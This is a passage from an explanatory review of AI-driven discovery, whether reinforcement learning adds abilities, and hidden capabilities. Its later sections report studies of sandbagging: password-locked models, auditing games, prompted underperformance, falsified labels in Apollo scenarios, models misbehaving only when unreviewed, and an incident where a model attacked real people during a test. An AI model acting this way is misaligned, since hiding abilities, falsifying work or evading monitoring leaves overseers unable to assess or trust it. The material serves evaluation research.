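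Nobody can yet say much about the ideas in the Riemann proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Their objection concerns what mathematicians want from proofs, and does not show that the theorem is unproved or the argument unoriginal, since an argument can be original before anyone understands it. But until people extract the proof's ideas, they cannot tell whether it is a new kind of mathematics or an enormous application of known methods.

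Human experts can work through at least some AI proofs. They have already done so for a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called its implications "staggering".

### Results that somebody already had

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil later deleted it. The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that contained one. Finding these papers was useful, but GPT-5 had not worked out the solutions itself.

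A dispute in biology is harder to settle. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and an array of repeated DNA. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

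Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Anthropic's team gave AI agents a single task, finding new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports. While examining the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noted a repeating pattern that was visible "by eye". It then counted the copies and looked for earlier reports of anything similar.

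Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same enzymes with colleagues for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that the team had known of the repeats for more than a year without publishing and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to the New York Times article that the Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really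 make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Mestre's account is right, someone already knew of the pattern, even if nobody had published it. It may still have been new to the model. The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, relies on session transcripts, which record an agent finding the repeats in the data. People had a larger part in the later analysis, which they directed while Claude wrote and ran the code.

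Some biologists also question whether this was a discovery. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their argument that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is finding out what the system does. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active.

### Choosing questions, building theories and working without a checker

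In each of the mathematical cases, people had already chosen a problem worth solving and stated it precisely. The enzyme search is a partial exception, because the agent followed up an anomaly that nobody had pointed out to it. The mathematician Terence Tao expects people to go on deciding which results matter and what research should pursue, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. That is partly a view about what people should do. It is hard to test whether models could choose questions well, because the value of a good question may not be clear for years.

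Evidence on whether models can build theories is only starting to appear. In December 2026, Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory and wrote that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition". A definition that leads to solutions to many separate problems comes close to a new theory, and would go well beyond what Brown described in May. But Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, could not find the definition in any form, so other mathematicians cannot yet judge how new it is.

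A checker such as Lean shows a model which attempts to keep during the search and lets other people confirm the result afterwards. AlphaEvolve, an older Google DeepMind system, depends on a checker. A language model proposes changes to a program, software scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, on 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result in 23 cases and matched it in 36. The total of 67 includes the problems where it did neither, whereas a list of solved problems does not show how many others a model attempted.

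The recent successes come from more than one system. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two proofs give different numerical bounds, so they cannot be identical.

Results are weaker where no program can check the answer. People have to run laboratory experiments to work out what ART does. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

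### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of scientific originality, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The examiners would know the right answer, and the training text, if properly dated, could not contain it. They could also measure success against known figures. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory of general relativity gives about 1.75, and it also explains a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers. A model that only repeated the physics of 1911 would give the smaller figure for starlight.

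The test is also relevant to the argument about recombination. Special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and the observations of Mercury were all in print by 1911. Anyone who dismissed a successful model as merely combining them would have to say the same of Einstein.

A failure would be harder to interpret. The surviving text from before 1912 is probably a small fraction of the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus trained on, so a model trained only on that text might be too weak at physics. A success could also come from later knowledge that leaked into the training data, such as a modern preface in a scanned book or hints in the fine-tuning examples. And if the examiners ask for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, they give the model a question that Einstein had to choose for himself.

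## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. If it does, the argument that models only recombine their training text is weaker. Some think that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Others think it mostly makes them reliably solve problems they could already solve sometimes, which would be elicitation rather than teaching. Most experiments compare a base model with the same model after RLVR.

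### How RLVR changes a model

In a typical set-up, the model writes eight answers to the same problem, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training software then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

If one of the eight answers is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens accordingly. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any harmless mistake in a correct answer.

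If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers includes both correct and wrong ones as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the probability that each answer is correct. With eight answers and a 1% success rate, only 7.7% of groups include both, and with a success rate of zero, none do.

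Reinforcement learning could still help a model solve a problem it has never solved before. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on problems it sometimes solves could also improve its performance on that one. The main empirical question is how often this happens.

### Counting success over many attempts

To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so testers usually make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. For each problem they then calculate:

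pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, two of them correct, and the tester wants to estimate pass@3. Of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The published figure is the average over all problems.

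Large values of k can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss. A model with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries, because 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92.

But a correct answer may also be a lucky guess. Many of these studies use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 answers at random has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models do not guess uniformly, but success at large k still does not necessarily show reasoning. For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as an imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

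Failure at large k, such as 256 tries, also does not show that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves it once in 500 tries on average will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

### Base models that catch up

In the best-known comparison, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using the same prompt before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR-trained models did clearly better with one try at each problem. When both were given tens or hundreds of tries, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.

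One experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, during training on olympiad-level problems. The table shows the model's results on problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The success rate at one try nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries fell by about five percentage points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, another version of the model solved 19 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The base model had solved 23, including all 19 of those.

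Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RLVR-trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The solutions had low perplexity, so the base model might well have written them, though this check covered only two problems. The researchers concluded that the reasoning of current RLVR models stays within the limits of the base model. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised success at every number of tries.

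A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29. Much of the improvement from short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

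### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether lucky guesses had distorted their results. Of the 25 hardest word problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning, as did five of six AIME problems. The pattern was similar in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

These checks covered few of the hardest problems, and a larger one gave a different result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted an attempt as successful only if the answer and the written reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. The 32-billion-parameter base model caught up as usual when only the answer counted, but when the reasoning also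 counted, the RLVR-trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 tries. The gap was larger for the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was much smaller on two easier tests and disappeared on one that includes many physics problems. The method also relies on a small model as judge, though the researchers read some of the disputed cases and agreed with its rejections. In programming, where guessing is not a serious problem, they found that RLVR raised two models' success even at large k. Both had started from a distilled model rather than a plain base model, which may be one reason the result differs from Yue and colleagues'.

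A model may not use the reasoning it writes, so correct written reasoning is not certain proof either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the answer depended less on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. RLVR can therefore improve a model's answers without improving its written reasoning.

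### Longer training, partial credit and a teacher's help

If RLVR can only reward what a model already produces, changing the training might expand what the model can solve. *ProRL*, a 2025 study from NVIDIA, trained a model for longer and on more kinds of task. It suggests that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. *ProRL* reports that the extra training expanded what the model could solve, but that progress eventually stalled. Wen and colleagues note that the study also found new patterns of reasoning, along with some loss of performance at large k.

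Another option is to reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model earned a growing reward for each correct step towards a solution, so it could learn even from a failed attempt. Its rate of exactly correct answers rose above 90%, and some of its solutions combined steps differently from the reference solutions. Rewarding partial progress requires a reliable way to score individual steps, which many problems lack.

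In a June 2026 curriculum study, Cai and colleagues gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 256 tries at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions for 20 to 43 of the hard or unsolved problems. Each model trained on these solutions, then went through ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeated the whole cycle three times.

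On three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 tries, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that the base models had solved.

This is evidence that a model can move beyond its starting point, but it does not show that RLVR alone is enough. The teacher's solutions came from outside, and the study did not test a model that had seen those solutions but had not gone through the later reinforcement learning. Some of the base models also did suspiciously badly. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of the problems on one test, MATH500, at the first try, compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' study. Another model, the same one Wen and colleagues used to judge reasoning, solved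 only 15.2%, even though it had already learned to reason at length. The prompt or the output limit may have lowered these scores, and the gains from training may partly reflect adaptation to the test conditions.

### How training loses solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) offers an explanation of how rewarding correct answers could make a problem unsolvable. The explanation is based on problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough to solve them at least once in many tries.

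Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. If training samples attempts in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups contain no correct answer, so the problem usually has no direct effect on training. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning from easier problems, and its answers become less varied. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, its answers to the hard problem can become less varied too. If the rare correct solution becomes too unlikely before a reward reinforces it, the model may stop finding it.

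Zhou tested this by adding a safeguard to training. Before training, the base model makes eight attempts at each problem. If none succeeds, training holds the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying the usual rewards. On the olympiad-level test, the safeguard raised pass@256 to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary RLVR and 69.1% for the base model. It also improved success with a single attempt. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems, compared with 91 with the safeguard.

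The mechanism is plausible because part of it follows from the arithmetic of small groups, but the measurements need independent confirmation. They come from a one-author workshop paper on a single model family. Its average scores for the base model and ordinary RLVR on the olympiad-level test match Yue and colleagues' figures to the decimal, so it is unclear whether they are an independent replication. The paper also reports about 201 lost problems in total across all difficulty levels, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 654 at one level.

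Other researchers are still trying to prevent the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, October 2026) changes the training method to favour weights whose rewards hold up under small disturbances. It reports higher pass@256 with no loss of accuracy on a single try. If such methods work, the narrowing is a side effect of particular training methods and not inherent to RLVR.

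### Borrowing a few choices from the RLVR-trained model

Comparing scores before and after training does not show what changed in the answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the change by interfering with a base model while it wrote. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.00% to 19.32%.

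In the main experiment, the base model and the RLVR-trained model read the same text, and the software compared their most likely next tokens at every step. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the software inserted the RLVR-trained model's choice. With one attempt per problem, this mixture solved 18.44% of the problems, compared with 10.00% for the base model and 19.32% for the RLVR-trained model, so it recovered about 91% of the gain from RLVR.

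The RLVR-trained model almost always began with "Alright", while the base model began in many different ways. So the researchers also forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and then let it generate the rest itself, which recovered 35% of the gain.

| How the answer was produced | Correct at one try (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 |
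| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74 |
| Base model, with the RLVR-trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.44 |
| RLVR-trained model alone | 19.32 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 |

Like the phrase "think step by step", "Alright" can only bring out abilities the base model already had. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explains that such a word can work because certain openings tend to come before worked reasoning in the training data, and the model continues the pattern. When the researchers replaced one of these cues in the training data with an arbitrary token, that token began to trigger reasoning instead. The effect therefore depends on the training data, and a base model trained on few worked solutions might gain nothing from "Alright".

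The 4% result is harder to interpret. The base model wrote about 96% of the text, so it could carry out most of the steps once something had steered it in the right direction. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the other 4% was roughly 250 tokens per answer, and each one affects everything that follows. The result therefore doesn't show that the base model could have done as well alone, just as a chess novice who wins with a grandmaster's advice on two of his 50 moves hasn't shown that he could have won without it.

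Other results suggest that the borrowed choices reflect real skill. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording or content, and only 2.6% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". The RLVR-trained model uses "Wait" often, but inserting it by a fixed rule cut the base model's success rate by more than half. RLVR had apparently made the model better at choosing when to stop and check, which a simple rule could not imitate.

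The researchers also tested whether RLVR merely exaggerates the base model's preferences. They used a sampling method that strongly favours likely answers, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This did not consistently improve results on the AIME problems, but the method had trouble with long answers and may not have worked as intended.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models at 256 tries. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the RLVR-trained model 61.4% and the mixture 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the RLVR-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. These figures weaken the case for inferring equal ability from equal pass@256 scores. A model that varies its approach benefits more from extra tries than one that repeats itself, so RLVR could teach useful choices and still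 leave pass@256 unchanged. The study does not establish that RLVR made possible any solution the base model could never have found. The researchers tested the opening word only on the 4-billion-parameter model.

### From small open models to the leading systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a few hundred to a thousand training steps. Leading developers train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning, and they publish too little for outsiders to repeat the comparison. In a conference presentation, Yue and colleagues reported finding the same pattern in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, which they described as close to the frontier in 2025. They still limited their conclusion to RLVR as the open-source community then practised it.

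Some of the findings should apply at any scale. If the developer uses the basic method and rewards only the final answer, a group of attempts that all fail gives a large model no training signal either. But a long training run can work up to the hardest problems through easier ones. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right 30% of the time, and the errors are independent, it would complete the whole task about once in 170,000 tries, too rarely for any ordinary test to detect. If training on shorter tasks raised its success rate to 95% per step, it would complete the long task in about 60% of tries. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the ability to do the whole task would, for practical purposes, be new.

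More training on more varied problems gives this kind of build-up more chances to occur, and *ProRL* is modest evidence that it can happen. Tools and feedback during the task could also help, because they let a model learn from information its base version never had. The small-model studies are therefore good evidence that short RLVR mostly makes existing skills more reliable, but weak evidence for a limit on what the leading systems can learn.

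Those systems have since produced proofs of famous open problems, which no base model is likely to reach by guessing. But the companies have not released the base models for comparison, so the proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would allow a more direct test at large scale, because DeepSeek trained it from an openly available base model using only reinforcement learning. Researchers could give both models thousands of tries at problems that require a full, machine-checked proof, so that a lucky final answer would not count.

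## Abilities that tests miss and abilities that models withhold

A hidden capability is an ability that a model has but a test did not show. Sometimes nobody has drawn the ability out, because the prompt, tools, number of tries or computing budget was inadequate. For example, a tester who gave the base model Qwen2.5-7B one try at each olympiad-level problem, instead of 256, would have badly underestimated it. In other cases the model holds the ability back, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and the performance that a better effort by the tester would have drawn out.

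### Three explanations for one low score

Suppose a model gets 27 out of 100 four-option chemistry questions right, about what guessing would give. The model may know no chemistry. It may know a lot but need to write out its calculations, while the prompt allowed only a single letter. Or it may know the answers and choose enough wrong ones to look ignorant. We can't tell which from the score alone. In principle, Harding and Sharadin's definition separates the last case from the others, since a model that picks wrong answers on purpose is not attempting the task.

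A score far below chance is more informative. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists give to patients they suspect of exaggerating an impairment. A patient who cannot answer will score at chance, so one who scores significantly lower must know the right answers and be avoiding them. Someone guessing on the chemistry test would get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 attempts.

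Models that underperform on purpose do not always score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that small models told to do badly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Llama-3-8B, for example, chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that chooses by position scores at about chance, as does a model that doesn't know the answers. Lopsided choices are some evidence of deliberate underperformance, but a weak model might also favour certain letters when it is guessing.

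### How better testing raises a score

A model can fail a question for several unrelated reasons, and each improvement to a test removes some of them. For example, a model might set up a mathematics problem correctly 80% of the time, calculate correctly 75% of the time, and give its answer in the required form 50% of the time. If these are independent, it scores 30%. A prompt that explains the form could raise the score to 60%, and letting the model run code for the calculation could raise it to 80%. With three tries per problem and software that recognises a correct answer, the score could reach 99%.

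The last step assumes that the model has the same 80% chance on every problem. If it always misreads a certain type of problem, more tries at that type won't help. The size of an elicitation gap also depends on what the tester allows. Here it is 50 points if the model gets one try and 69 if it gets three.

Real gaps between what a model can do and what tests show can also be large, as in GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games with and without better memory. Even a single word can affect results, as it did when researchers forced a small base model to begin its answers with "Alright". But testers can't try every prompt and tool, so nobody can measure a model's full gap.

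This makes it hard to put an upper limit on a strong model's abilities. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to find such a limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that these tasks could not establish a limit. Mythos 5 sometimes failed, for instance by misreading subtle instructions, but a clearer prompt might have prevented some of those failures. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the tests, the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

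### How little training reveals an ability

If prompts and tools don't bring out an ability, a tester can train the model briefly on the task, though too much training could teach the ability instead of revealing it. To find out how little training is enough, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know about.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by password-locking. They trained a model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a certain password. With the password, the model showed its full ability, so the researchers knew what a good elicitation method should recover without the password. They found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it, but fine-tuning was less reliable when good demonstrations were not available. The models in those experiments are now old, but later researchers have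 kept the method because it lets them check results against a known answer, which tests of ordinary models lack.

Researchers can measure how much training a model needed by counting demonstrations or, with Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, by counting information. In November 2026, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues tried a third measure, the share of the weights that the training may change. They wanted to find behaviours that a model shows only in rare circumstances, which an auditor might never think to test.

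They first trained five versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. For example, one version left clear risks out of its answers, and another recommended quick fixes that would do long-term harm. Five control models did not have these habits. Ten kinds of attack, such as writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, could not distinguish the altered models from the controls.

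The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behaviour, but let the training change only a randomly chosen fraction of the weights. When that fraction was 5%, every model that already had the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly after training than its control did. This is probably because the network already contained most of what the behaviour requires, so a small change was enough to make it appear on ordinary prompts.

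The difference between models appears only when training can change the right fraction of their weights. If it can change too few, no model learns anything, and if it can change all of them, every model learns the behaviour. The difference was largest at 3 to 10% for most of the five behaviours, but one, leaving a task unfinished, needed 10 to 50%.

To compare behaviours that are not equally easy to learn, Kane and colleagues divided the score after limited training by the score after training without the limit. They applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had not been altered for the experiment. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, which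 agrees with the search.

An auditor does not need exact examples of the hidden behaviour. In a further test on seven models from another team, the method still distinguished the models from the original model when the training examples were related to each hidden behaviour only by topic. But the auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour, and the researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

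The study also concerns what models tend to do more than what they can do. Any of these models can leave out a warning, whereas solving an olympiad problem takes skill. The same comparison might work for abilities, since a model that hides a skill might need a smaller change than one that lacks it. Kane and colleagues did not test this, and a skill may require changes to more of the network even when the model already has most of the skill.

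### An audit with known sandbaggers

A large elicitation gap does not show whether the model was holding back. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to test whether auditors could tell when a model was holding back. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two were sandbaggers, password-locked to underperform on some tests. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when the prompt contained the password. The other three were honest, and their scores could be no more than five points below those of the model they came from. To mislead the auditors, the team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

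The team of three or four auditors had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, they had a weaker model that they knew was honest. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts, and look for signs of deception using probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity.

They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. Prompting was unreliable. The locked models had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural, while the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many of the tests, but the double negatives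 caused false positives.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. One answer cannot teach a whole subject, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

The auditors used this method to find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five models correctly. The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. An honest model may also do better after seeing an example of the kind of answer the test expects. A jump in score therefore shows that there is an elicitation gap, but not what caused it.

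The cause of a low score may not matter to somebody who only wants to know what a model can do. They can train the model on a demonstration and use the higher score, as Taylor and colleagues recommend developers do for now. The cause matters more to somebody deciding whether to trust the model with other work, since a model that hides its ability in chemistry might hide other things.

The remedy is also narrow. Demonstrations from tests on which a model was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on tests where it was, and neither did training it not to refuse. The tester therefore needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question in doubt. Such an answer is easy to supply in school mathematics but difficult for a task that neither people nor any trusted model can do, where a hidden ability would matter most.

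### Why trained sandbaggers may be poor stand-ins

No one has a collection of models known to sandbag on their own, so researchers build substitutes. Taylor and colleagues describe several ways these substitutes could mislead, not all in the same direction.

A password-locked model has underperformance built into its weights, so it can underperform without reasoning about it. A model that sandbagged to serve a goal might first write out its reasoning that it was being tested and that a low score would help. An auditor could read that reasoning, so such a model could be easier to catch than a locked one. Auditors lose some of this advantage if models can plan without writing the plan down.

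However, underperformance could be harder to remove from a model with a goal of its own, which might recognise an attempt to draw out its abilities and resist it. A lock added by further training is perhaps a fairly shallow change that a little more training can undo. The success of a single demonstration is therefore weaker evidence about a model with its own goal than about the locked models.

The experiment was also small, with one team of auditors and ten models for the final contest and an earlier trial. All the sandbaggers in the final contest came from one base model. In the trial, where the other team made little effort to deceive the auditors, reading and prompting had mostly worked. The audit shows that experienced people can fail to find sandbaggers built to deceive them, but it can't provide a detection rate for ordinary models.

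A model could also come to underperform without having a goal and without anyone intending it. Taylor and colleagues mention a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it. Training a model not to refuse requests might also stop the open refusals but leave it giving poor answers instead. Password-locked models may be quite good stand-ins for these cases, because in these cases, too, the underperformance would be a trained habit.

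### Underperforming on request and without one

Researchers can easily show that a model can underperform when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers first measured models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and then asked the models to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and at following instructions were also more prone to underperform. This is not surprising, since doing badly on request is a way of following instructions, and it doesn't indicate what those models do when nobody asks them to underperform.

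The same caution applies to the best-known recent result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when asked to underperform on tests, could do so undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that its findings about Astra's ability to evade monitoring come largely from tests in which the company instructed it to do so.

Much less evidence exists on whether models sandbag without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had not yet seen models attempt this spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The institute later tested Astra in a simulated AI company, where the model helped with safety research. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging the work unprompted, and very few of it refusing to help.

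The testing organisation Apollo Research found behaviour closer to unprompted underperformance. In one of its scenarios, the model labelled data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would lead to harm, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The scenario was not an ability test, so falsifying labels is not sandbagging in the strict sense, but a model that does so deliberately is doing worse work than it could.

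The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it does not like. His worry is informed, but he offered no measurement to support it. The site also quotes OpenAI's assessment that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

That admission limits how much anyone can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance that a model is sandbagging at 10%. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the auditor's method catches nine in ten sandbagging models, but only to about 9% if it catches one in ten. The audit by Taylor and colleagues suggests that methods that don't use training are closer to the one-in-ten case, at least against models built to defeat them.

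The same reasoning does not support the claim that sandbagging is common. When a method that rarely detects sandbagging finds none, the result barely changes the auditor's opinion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

### Recognising a test

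A model that sandbags only in tests needs to be able to tell when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Recognition requires more than a correct belief, because a model that always believed it was being tested would be right in every test without having recognised anything.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and the justifications it gave were invalid. In the original incident, the model was being tested, but it was wrong about which people were part of the test.

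A fair measure therefore has to include ordinary use as well as tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models in tests and 333 records of models in real conversations and coding work. They showed each record to a model and asked it several questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

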